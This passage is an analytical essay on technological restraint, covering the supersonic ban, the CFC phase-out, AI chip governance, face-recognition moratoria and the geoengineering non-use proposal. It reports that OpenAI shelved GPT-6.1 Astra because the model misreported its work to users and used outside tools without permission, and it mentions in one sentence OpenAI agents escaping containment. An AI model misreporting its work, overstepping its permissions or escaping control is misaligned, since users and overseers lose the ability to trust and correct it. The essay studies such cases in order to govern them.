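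Koh and Sanguanmoo's model leaves out some of the main difficulties of restraint. It has one firm, no foreign rivals and a regulator who can always enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume that the firm loses something whenever society does. A company that profits from a harmful product would go straight to the cap whatever it knew, so society would gain nothing from the company's private knowledge, and the cap would be only as good as the regulator's own information.

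### The supersonic airliner

The United States abandoned its supersonic airliner before deployment. Congress ended funding for Boeing's design in 1971, before a prototype had flown. Opponents objected to its cost, its noise and its possible effects on the atmosphere.

In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over land. *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026) attributes the ban to opinion surveys in which people worried about the noise. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a pressure wave that people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. Military jets already made such booms, so regulators had evidence of what an airliner would do. They also had no American operators to compensate.

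The FAA's ban on supersonic flight was a restriction, because airlines could still fly at supersonic speed over the sea, as the British and French airliner Concorde did from 1976 to 2003, and the FAA could authorise individual flights over land. The rule limited speed rather than noise, so an aircraft whose boom never reached the ground still needed special permission. This gave manufacturers less reason to develop one.

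On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to lift the ban. The order gave the agency 180 days to do so and to set an interim noise standard, according to PolicyRisk. The FAA published its proposal on 2 July 2026, about seven months after the deadline. Knobbe Martens' *Supersonic Flight Could Return to the U.S. Soon* (2026) reports that the proposal would allow supersonic flight over land if the extra air pressure from the boom stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot.

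The U.S. Department of Transportation calls the old ban outdated because of better technology, flight techniques that keep booms from reaching the ground, and growing interest in supersonic travel. The technical reasons are stronger because they bear on whether the original harm would still occur. Growing interest shows only that the ban now prevents something more people want.

The 1973 decision was reasonable, but the regulators chose a poor way to carry it out. They had good evidence of harm and little evidence that anyone could prevent it. However, the ban included no condition for ending it, and no president ordered its repeal for 52 years. A noise limit would have protected people equally well and allowed quieter aircraft as soon as someone built them, although checking compliance along a whole route might have been difficult in 1973.

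### The CFC phase-out

Restraint before use would probably not have worked for CFCs. Chemists introduced them around 1930 as refrigerants that were neither flammable nor very toxic, unlike some of the substances then in use. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects living things from ultraviolet light. Nobody could have foreseen this in 1930, and a rule against new refrigerants would have kept people using more dangerous ones.

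By the late 1980s, factories were making about a million tonnes of CFCs a year for refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans, foams and cleaning fluids. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrial countries agreed to halve their production and consumption by the end of the century. In 1990 governments agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they changed the deadline for industrial countries to the start of 1996. Developing countries had until 2010, and richer countries paid into a fund to help them switch. By 2010, reported production had fallen almost to zero.

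Governments could tighten the limits because substitutes became available. Many spray-can makers switched to other propellants, and some manufacturers found ways to clean electronics without CFCs. Refrigerator makers first used HCFCs, which do much less damage to ozone, and later HFCs, which do none. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments are now restricting them too.

The treaty also allowed exemptions where substitutes were not ready. For example, manufacturers could keep using CFCs in asthma inhalers for some years, and laboratories could use small amounts. People could keep their old refrigerators because the treaty limited new production, not the use of existing equipment. These exceptions slightly delayed the end of CFC use but made the phase-out much easier to accept.

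CFCs fit the Collingridge dilemma only in part. People learned of the harm more than 40 years after the chemicals appeared, when industries depended on them. Parson explains that the response to such discoveries is slow because scientists sincerely disagree at first and companies with products to defend join the argument. But he also notes that control often becomes easier later, as inventors show that alternatives work and regulators can point to them. The cost of acting on CFCs fell in this way after 1974.

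Industrial countries phased out CFCs twenty-two years after the discovery that these chemicals could deplete the ozone layer. Stopping production prevented further damage but could not remove the CFCs already released, which remain in the atmosphere for decades.

### Are strict phase-outs more effective?

One successful phase-out does not show how well phase-outs usually work. In *Decline by design*, Trencher, Duygan and colleagues (2025) examined 233 policies for reducing the use of carbon-intensive technologies, fuels and practices. The policies come from reports submitted to the UN in December 2022 by ten countries: the United States, Japan, Germany, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, France, Italy, Poland and Kazakhstan.

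Slightly more than half of the policies were direct: they limited the old technology, for example by banning coal power. The rest were indirect and replaced it with something cleaner, such as by setting a target for electric car sales. Trencher and colleagues left out general subsidies for clean technology because people may add the new technology without giving up the old, as some households do when they buy an electric car as a second car.

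To measure a policy's "intensity", they scored it from 0 to 1 on each of these features and took the average:

- whether it is legally binding;
- whether it sets a number for the size of the reduction or a final date;
- how quickly the reduction should happen;
- whether it applies nationally;
- whether it covers most uses of the thing it targets;
- how large a reduction it seeks;
- for technologies only, whether it covers existing equipment as well as new.

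Under these rules, Germany's law to end coal power by 2038 would score 6.5 out of 7, or about 0.93. It would lose half a point because the phase-out finishes after 2035. A voluntary scheme to replace boilers in one region's public buildings, with no target or date, would score close to zero.

Trencher and colleagues then compared intensity with governments' own estimates of how much each policy would cut emissions, using the 95 policies with usable estimates. The estimated cuts averaged 3.8 per cent of the sector's emissions for policies scoring above 0.5, and 1.1 per cent for those scoring 0.5 or less. The link remained statistically significant after they accounted for the sector and for whether the policy was direct.

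The evidence that direct policies work better than indirect ones is weaker. Direct policies had larger estimated effects when the researchers compared the two types without accounting for intensity, but the difference was no longer significant once they did. Direct policies tend to be stricter, which could explain much of their apparent advantage. They had larger estimated effects in industry and waste, but not in transport or in energy and buildings.

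The intensity result is also less impressive than it first appears, because the estimates are forecasts and governments do not publish all the assumptions behind them. The intensity score also includes the size and coverage of the planned reduction, so a policy that aims to cut more will tend to have a larger estimated effect. A better test would compare the scores with emissions measured several years later.

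Even if strict policies are more effective, they are often harder to adopt. Trencher and colleagues note that direct policies can cause job losses and force companies to write off valuable equipment, and that industries have used their influence to weaken or delay these policies. Indirect policies may meet less resistance because they offer companies something new to sell.

### Could governments lose the ability to restrain AI?

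A government can close a coal plant years after opening it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments may not be able to reverse course on AI so late. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. He considers a system in which governments limit the scale of AI training and gather large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and asks what could make that system impossible.

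AI models are hard to restrain after training, mainly because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Training a leading model may require 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run a copy. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even a developer that deleted a dangerous model might be unable to prove that no copies remained. Barnett therefore thinks governments should stop anyone from training such models, not just from releasing them.

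The spread of hardware would make this harder. Most AI computing power is now in a fairly small number of large data centres, but the number of chips elsewhere is growing through ordinary sales and smuggling. Even a tiny share of the world's chips, if hidden, could be enough for a dangerous training run.

Distributed training, which spreads one training run across many small sites, would add to the problem. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored groups of chips, monitor smaller groups or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Each measure would be more intrusive than watching a few large data centres, and a skilled developer might evade the traffic checks.

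More efficient training methods would make both problems worse, and they also weaken a fixed cap on computing. Barnett cites estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency that range from 3-fold to 60-fold. At some point, a single consumer chip might be enough to train a dangerous model.

He lists 15 developments that could weaken governments' ability to restrain AI. He judges five almost impossible to reverse, including better training methods and the creation of a dangerous model. Six would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of hardware and distributed training. The other four are reversible, such as states' refusal to accept inspections.

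Barnett's point about copying is his strongest, because it depends on how software works rather than on a forecast. Copying also reduces what a speed limit could achieve for AI. In the two-year example, a trial at one-tenth of full scale caused only one-tenth of the harm. If the trial created something that could spread and do full harm in both years, its average value would fall from 6.5 to −4.3, which is worse than either full use from the start or waiting.

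His case on hardware is less certain. Nobody knows how many hidden chips would be too many, and he acknowledges that governments would have no clear sign that they had passed a point of no return. He thinks new chips should be much easier to track than those already sold, because only a few factories make the most advanced ones. Governments that began tracking late might therefore still regain some control as old chips became obsolete, unless training methods improved faster.

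### The cost of a mistaken forecast

Barnett concludes that governments should prepare now, at what he considers relatively small cost. He wants them to track AI chips, keep chip manufacturing in a few places, partly through export controls, and require developers to report what their models can do. New chips would have to confirm their location to work. Governments would also limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips, though these buyers could rent computing power from large data centres instead.

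None of this would stop AI development, so adopting it mistakenly would do much less harm than a mistaken ban. Reporting rules mostly require staff and paperwork, but other measures have larger drawbacks. Limits on chip sales would make smaller companies and universities depend on a few large providers. A chip that must confirm its location could fail, or give a government a means of control that it later abused. Barnett does not estimate the size of these drawbacks.

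A rough calculation shows when these preparations would be justified. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that governments will one day need to restrain AI, and that preparing now raises their chance of succeeding by 20 percentage points. The preparations are then worth up to 2 per cent of the harm that successful restraint would prevent, which is a lot if that harm is a global catastrophe. But they would be worth little if governments could restrain AI just as well without them, or if it were already too late to restrain it.

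Koh and Sanguanmoo quote the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in an 1872 satire that the rapid progress of machines should be "checked while we can still check it". Following this advice literally would have meant giving up most of the benefits of modern industry. The argument that we may be unable to stop a technology later could justify stopping almost any technology at almost any time, so it also needs evidence that the particular technology is dangerous.

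Koh and Sanguanmoo also think the 2023 call for a six-month AI pause "seems premature" in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face. Hindsight is also a poor test of a decision made under uncertainty. In the two-year example, full use from the start turns out well 70 per cent of the time, but waiting is still the better choice if it reveals the truth.

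The least burdensome preparations for a possible halt to AI development are the easiest to justify. Records of chip sales and reports on what models can do would help governments enforce existing export controls and investigate accidents, even if a halt was never needed. Limits on who may own chips have fewer uses besides enforcing a halt, so governments could make them temporary and renew them only if hidden computing power or distributed training was becoming a serious problem.

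## Who restrains and by what means

Barnett's plans for AI chips depend on governments, but other people can hold a technology back too. Each group controls something that a technology needs:

- **States** control legal permission, public money, patents, government orders, and their own laboratories and armed forces.
- **Scientists** control their skill and labour, and their approval as reviewers and editors.
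- **Companies** control products, investment, and the parts and insurance that other companies need.
- **Members of the public** control their votes, their custom, and their cooperation as patients, volunteers and donors.

Withholding something stops a technology only if nobody else will supply it. An employer can easily replace one scientist who refuses a job, but not a whole profession.

### Ten instruments and four resources

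The British political scientist Christopher Hood sorted the instruments of government by the resource they use. IPPA's *The Policy Instrument Approaches* (2017) defines the four resources:

- **Information**, which Hood called "nodality": a position at the centre of social and information networks.
- **Authority**: the legal or official power to command or prohibit.
- **Money**, or "treasure": funds and other things that a government can exchange.
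- **Organisation**: people, skills, land, buildings and technology.

Page and McLean (2025), in *Christopher Hood*, explain that a government can use each resource both to change what people do and to find out what they are doing. For example, a government that funds research can attach conditions to the money and ask for reports. Hood doubted that his scheme had much practical use beyond making sense of complexity and perhaps making policymakers think harder. If a government restrains a technology by ceasing to use a resource, it may also lose a source of information.

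| Instrument | Main resource | Whom it binds | Whom it misses | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal prohibition | Authority | Everyone in the country | People who do the work abroad | A new law |
| Licensing | Authority | Anyone who needs the licence | Foreign operators | The licensing body, within the limits of its law |
| Refusal of patents | Authority | Nobody directly; inventors lose the exclusive right to sell | Governments, hobbyists and firms that rely on secrecy | A new rule, though it comes too late for inventions already published |
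| Funding withdrawal | Money | Those who receive the money | Work with private or foreign money | The next budget or an official's decision |
| Liability and insurance | Authority of the courts; insurers' money | Anyone with assets to lose | Firms too poor to pay for the harm, and harm that nobody can trace | A law, a court ruling or new insurance terms |
| Refusal to buy | Money | The buyer | Every other customer | The next purchase |
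| Professional rules | Closest to authority | Members, and people who need their approval | Outsiders | A decision by the profession |
| Company policy | The company's own money and organisation | The company and, through contracts, its customers | Competitors | A decision by managers |
| Boycott | Customers' money | Nobody; it puts pressure on sellers | Firms that sell mainly to governments or other firms | Customers losing interest |
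| Referendum | Authority of the voters | The government, if the result is binding | Other countries | Another vote or, in some countries, an act of parliament |

None of the ten relies mainly on information, but limits on publication do, and a boycott needs information to get started.

People can also avoid a national restriction by crossing a border. Under British law, for example, a woman could not conceive with frozen sperm taken from her comatose husband, because he had not consented in writing. Cook-Deegan recounts that the solution was to export the sperm to another European Union country and carry out the treatment there.

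The last four instruments in the table do not fit Hood's scheme well, because he was classifying what governments can do. Howlett's *What Is a Policy Instrument?* defines policy instruments as techniques that involve using state authority or deliberately limiting it. By that definition, a company that voluntarily withdraws a product is not using a policy instrument. Like a government, a company has money and organisation, but it can bind only its staff and the people who sign contracts with it. Professional rules resemble authority but have little effect on someone who doesn't need colleagues' approval. A boycott depends on thousands of people each deciding to withhold their own money. A referendum uses state authority, but the voters may use it against the government.

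### Fetal and IVF research without federal money

The United States has withheld public money from research on human fetuses and on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. In 1974, after news that the NIH was supporting some fetal research, Congress suspended most research on living fetuses before or after an abortion until a national commission reported. The commission recommended allowing research that was meant to benefit the fetus or posed only minimal risk. It also recommended a review body that could approve exceptions.

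The US government created an Ethics Advisory Board and prohibited federal funding of IVF research that the board had not reviewed. In 1979 the board found some IVF research acceptable. But Patricia Harris, the responsible cabinet secretary, decided not to fund it, partly because thousands of people had written to her in opposition, according to the US Conference of Catholic Bishops' *A New Assault on the Smallest Humans?*

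The board closed in 1980 after its budget went to a new presidential commission, but the rule requiring its review stayed in force. Researchers therefore had no way to get the review they needed for federal IVF funding. Any later secretary could have solved this by appointing a new board. Otis Bowen intended to do so but left office just before signing its charter. People often called the result a moratorium, but Cook-Deegan calls it a ban.

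Private clinics carried on, using patients' fees, donations and other private money. By 1988 about 169 American programmes offered IVF or a closely related treatment, and some had never produced a birth. That year Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the government had lost its "most direct line of authority" over embryo research and infertility treatment. Cook-Deegan, who quotes this assessment, adds that by not funding the research, the government became unable to control or even monitor it. Some countries that paid for IVF through national health insurance seem to have supervised it better, probably because they could restrict payment to licensed clinics.

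The American government had little control over IVF clinics, but where it funded research, its rules could also cover work it did not pay for. In July 1980 Martin Cline, a department head at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Naples, Italy. He had told both that he would not use recombinant DNA. American rules on human experiments still applied because his university had agreed to follow them for all its researchers, wherever they worked and whoever paid. Cline resigned as head of department, lost several grants, and for three years had to attach the investigators' report to his new research proposals.

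When Congress stopped the funding, it put no other form of oversight in its place. It could have required private clinics to hold licences, as Britain later did.

Many supporters of the policy also wanted to avoid paying for work they thought was wrong, even if it continued without them. The bishops' conference objected that IVF involves discarding large numbers of embryos, and cited a 1984 study in which only 4 per cent of 14,585 embryos from 62 European centres survived to birth. Cook-Deegan writes that lawmakers knew private work would go on. The policy largely kept federal money out of the research (he mentions only one possible breach), but it did not hold back the technology.

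Reversing a funding decision can also be unpredictable. In 1985 Congress again suspended most federally funded fetal research, this time until a congressional ethics committee had reported. The committee lost its funding in 1989 without producing a report, and the suspension lasted until 1993. An NIH panel then recommended conditions for funding embryo research, but within hours President Clinton rejected one of its recommendations by refusing to fund the creation of embryos for research. In 1995 Congress imposed a broader ban through an amendment to the annual spending law. The amendment was named partly after Jay Dickey, whose other amendment halted most federal research on gun injuries.

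A ban in an annual spending law expires unless Congress renews it, so opponents can try to remove it every year. Because the same bill funds the departments of health, labour and education, a dispute about embryo research can delay all three budgets.

### IBM, Amazon and Microsoft on face recognition

In June 2020, as Americans protested against the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies limited their sales of face recognition within days of each other. IBM told Congress that it would no longer offer "general purpose" face recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition software for one year, hoping to give Congress time to pass suitable rules (Fortune, 2020). Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights" (Bailey, 2020).

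These decisions cost the companies different amounts. IBM made the broadest promise but had little to lose. The Hustle's *Big Tech is social distancing from facial recognition, sort of* describes IBM's facial recognition business as already minimal and quotes the Associated Press's view that leaving it was "unlikely to affect its bottom line". Amazon had been under pressure for longer. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union found that Amazon's Rekognition software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mug shots, though Amazon disputed the test. Some Amazon investors had also urged the company to stop selling the software to the police.

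Three years later IBM signed a £54.7 million contract with the British Home Office for a system that would let immigration officers and the police match photographs of people against a database. Wilding notes in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that in September 2020 IBM had described this type of matching as the one most likely to be used for mass surveillance and racial profiling. IBM denied breaking its promise, saying the system was not general-purpose and could not take in video, which is usually needed to pick out faces in a crowd. The distinction is real, but few readers of the 2020 letter would have expected IBM to be supplying face matching to the police by 2023.

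Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely in 2021 without explaining why. In January 2024 a government list showed that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* reports Amazon's reply that the moratorium covers only police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations. The original announcement had referred to "police use" of the technology, and archived copies of Amazon's terms include the limit to criminal investigations only from 26 June 2020, about two weeks later. The FBI may not be using the software on faces, since the list mentions finding images of nudity, weapons and explosives, but the agency declined to comment.

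A former employee has also accused Amazon of selling face recognition to British police and, indirectly, to Russia. Amazon says it has kept its promise, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*.

Microsoft's promise changed the least. In 2023, its policy still banned the use of its face service by or for state and local police in the United States, though this wording does not mention federal agencies.

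Even if all three companies had kept to the broadest reading of their promises, police departments could have bought the technology elsewhere. *Tech Giants Face Off With Police* notes that other companies continued to serve them. The promises may still have encouraged lawmakers to act, as Amazon and Microsoft said they wanted, but a company cannot make a legislature pass a law. The companies also wrote, interpreted and enforced their own rules. A customer or campaigner who wants a more reliable promise should ask the company to define the forbidden use in a contract, name the customers the promise covers and announce any change in advance.

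### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model itself behaved, rather than how customers might use it. The company had planned to launch it in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, but the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

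*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports why the company cancelled the release. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

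OpenAI had already delayed GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model whose release it abandoned. In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company had paused parts of its work on Astra because of the model's hacking abilities, but still intended to release it. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with stronger protections against harmful hacking, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026).

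OpenAI probably gave up more than IBM had, because it cancelled a finished product shortly before launch. But the sacrifice is hard to measure. An assistant that misreports its own work is a worse product, and an embarrassing failure could have driven customers away, so safety and profit partly favored the same decision. The loss was also brief. Zvi's newsletter *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covered the release of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

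The decision bound only OpenAI, so rivals remained free to release their own models. It also restricted only deployment. Shelving a model does not delete it, and OpenAI said it would go on to improve the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable.

The face-recognition promises covered years of future sales, which gave the companies time to find exceptions. OpenAI's decision covered only one model and is easier to check, because anyone can see whether GPT-6.1 Astra is on sale. But OpenAI made no promise about the next model that falls short, and outsiders know its reasons for the decision mainly from its own staff.

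### The Austrian vote on Zwentendorf

Voters can stop a technology that the government and the industry both want. By 1978 Austria had finished its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, and needed only to start it up. The government put the question to a referendum on 5 November, and 50.5 per cent voted against, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes out of about 3.2 million. Some may have voted No to oppose Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who had staked his reputation on a Yes vote, rather than to oppose nuclear power.

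The station was completed but has never produced nuclear power, so Austria abandoned the technology rather than relinquishing it. In December 1978 parliament banned generating electricity by nuclear fission. An attempt to reopen the question failed in 1985, and in 1999 parliament wrote the ban into constitutional law. A very narrow result thus became much harder to reverse than most company policies or budget decisions.

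The vote also had drawbacks that voters could not fully control. Utilities had already spent heavily on the reactor, and they later built a coal-fired power station nearby that used the grid connection meant for it. The referendum also could not stop neighbouring countries from building reactors close to the border. A vote before construction would have wasted less money, but people would have had less reason to pay attention to a plant that had not been built.

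### Five instruments in one agreement

The proposed Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement combines several instruments. Biermann, Oomen and colleagues (2022), in *Solar Geoengineering*, set out the proposal in an academic article, and 63 scholars supported it in an open letter the same day. *The Case for a Solar Geoengineering Non-use Agreement* asks governments to accept five prohibitions and measures, which use all four of Hood's resources:

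| Commitment | Resource | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| No national research funding to develop the technology | Money | Companies and private donors |
| No outdoor experiments | Authority | Researchers in countries that stay out |
| No patents | Authority | Anyone who does not need a profit |
| No deployment, even of technology that others developed | Organisation | States that stay out |
| No acceptance as a policy option in international bodies | Information | Governments that discuss it elsewhere |

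The five commitments cover some of one another's gaps. A private donor could still replace the public money, for example, but would have nowhere to test the technology outdoors in a member country, and a company would have little hope of a profitable patent. But all five apply only within countries that join, or to the conduct of their governments. A state determined to cool its own climate could refuse to sign and do everything the commitments rule out.

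Supporters of a non-use agreement argue that the current international political system cannot govern planetary-scale solar geoengineering inclusively and justly. If they are right, more research would not solve the main problem, which is that some countries would control the world's temperature and others would live with the results. The launch statement, which Hulme published in *International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering*, adds that betting on such a technology threatens commitments to cut emissions. The open letter also warns against "normalization", in which people come to treat solar geoengineering as an ordinary policy option before anyone has decided to use it.

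The main criticism of the proposed non-use agreement on solar geoengineering is that it would discourage research of every kind. SRM360 warns of a "severe chilling effect", since the agreement would stop public funding and outdoor work and make the subject look illegitimate. Even a sympathetic reader could take it as a general ban. The University of Sydney's *Experts call for an international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering* (2022), which announced that one of the university's professors had signed the letter, described it as a call for "a ban on research". The five commitments would still allow privately funded laboratory work and computer modelling.

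The effects of such restraint depend heavily on what counts as developing the technology. A computer model that estimates how reflecting sunlight would change rainfall could help one government plan to use it and give another a reason to oppose it. If funding agencies refused to fund research for either purpose, governments would know less about what non-members could do and what damage they might cause, repeating the American mistake over IVF. The ban on outdoor experiments would restrict private work more than the IVF rule did, but it would give governments no information about what private researchers were learning indoors.

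Supporters also want to discourage some research, because they think it makes deployment more likely. They could address part of the criticism by allowing public funding for risk studies and atmospheric monitoring but not for equipment and delivery methods. The two categories would sometimes be hard to separate, but funding agencies already judge a project's purpose when deciding whether to fund it.

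No country has adopted the agreement. In the United States, legislators have preferred prohibition, and bills to ban solar geoengineering have come before Congress and 37 states since 2023. Supporters of the state bills often draw on the "chemtrails" conspiracy theory, which holds that aircraft secretly spray chemicals on the population. SRM360 says that Tennessee's law has had little practical effect because the spraying it was meant to stop is not happening.

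### Why numbers matter

Whether an instrument is enough depends partly on how many actors have to hold back. If each of *n* independent actors holds back with probability *p*, the chance that all of them do is *p*^*n*. With 20 actors and a probability of 0.95 each, this is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

Each actor is very likely to hold back, yet somebody will probably go ahead. The table gives the chance that everyone holds back for other values:

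| Each actor's probability | 5 actors | 20 actors | 50 actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.61 |

For a 90 per cent chance that all 20 hold back, each would need to do so with a probability of about 0.995. The same formula applies to time. A single actor that holds back with probability 0.95 each year also has only a 36 per cent chance of doing so for all 20 years.

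Restraint can therefore become more reliable if each actor is more likely to hold back or if fewer actors must agree. If 20 actors each have a 5 per cent chance of going ahead, the chance that all hold back is 36 per cent. Halving the number of actors raises that chance to 60 per cent, and halving each actor's chance of going ahead has almost the same effect.

Criminal penalties, liability, professional rules and boycotts mainly raise the probability that each actor holds back, because they make going ahead more expensive or less respectable. A buyer with a large share of the market can do the same by refusing to buy. A company policy can raise the probability almost to 1 for that company, but it has little effect on the others. If three of the 20 actors were certain to hold back and the rest stayed at 0.95, the probability that all 20 would hold back would rise only from 0.36 to 0.42.

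Other instruments reduce the number of decisions on which restraint depends. If the 20 actors worked in four countries and each government could enforce a ban, only the four governments would have to hold back. If each had a 0.95 chance of doing so, the chance that all four would is 0.81. A licensing body or a referendum can also replace the choices of many companies in one country with a single decision. Export controls have a similar effect when only a few countries can supply a necessary part. So does insurance when nobody can operate without cover and only a few insurers offer it.

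Both refusing and granting patents can restrain a technology. Refusal makes the technology less profitable, so companies are more likely to leave it alone, but it also means that no patent owner can control how others use it. The owner of a patent on a necessary step could refuse everyone else permission to use that step, at least until the patent expired. In the 1980s a company sought a patent on a way of flushing embryos from the womb for transfer to another woman, and one argument for granting it was that the owner could train and monitor every clinic that used the method.

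Withdrawing public money from a field can increase the number of actors in it. A government that funds most of the research can stop or redirect it with one decision, but once researchers have moved to private clinics, each clinic decides for itself. Withdrawing the money restrains the field only if it drives out more people than private funders bring in, which did not happen with IVF.

The calculation matters most when one actor can cause nearly all the harm, as with mirror bacteria. It matters less for face recognition, where the harm grows with the number of police departments using it. If 19 out of 20 companies refused to sell it, they could prevent much of the harm even if the last one kept selling.

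The estimate of 0.36 also assumes that the 20 actors decide independently, which they seldom do. If all 20 followed the same leader, the chance that everyone held back would be 0.95. Biologists who doubted the need for the recombinant DNA pause still kept to it, partly because respected colleagues had called for it. But actors who follow one another can also change their minds together, so if the leader goes ahead, the other 19 may too.
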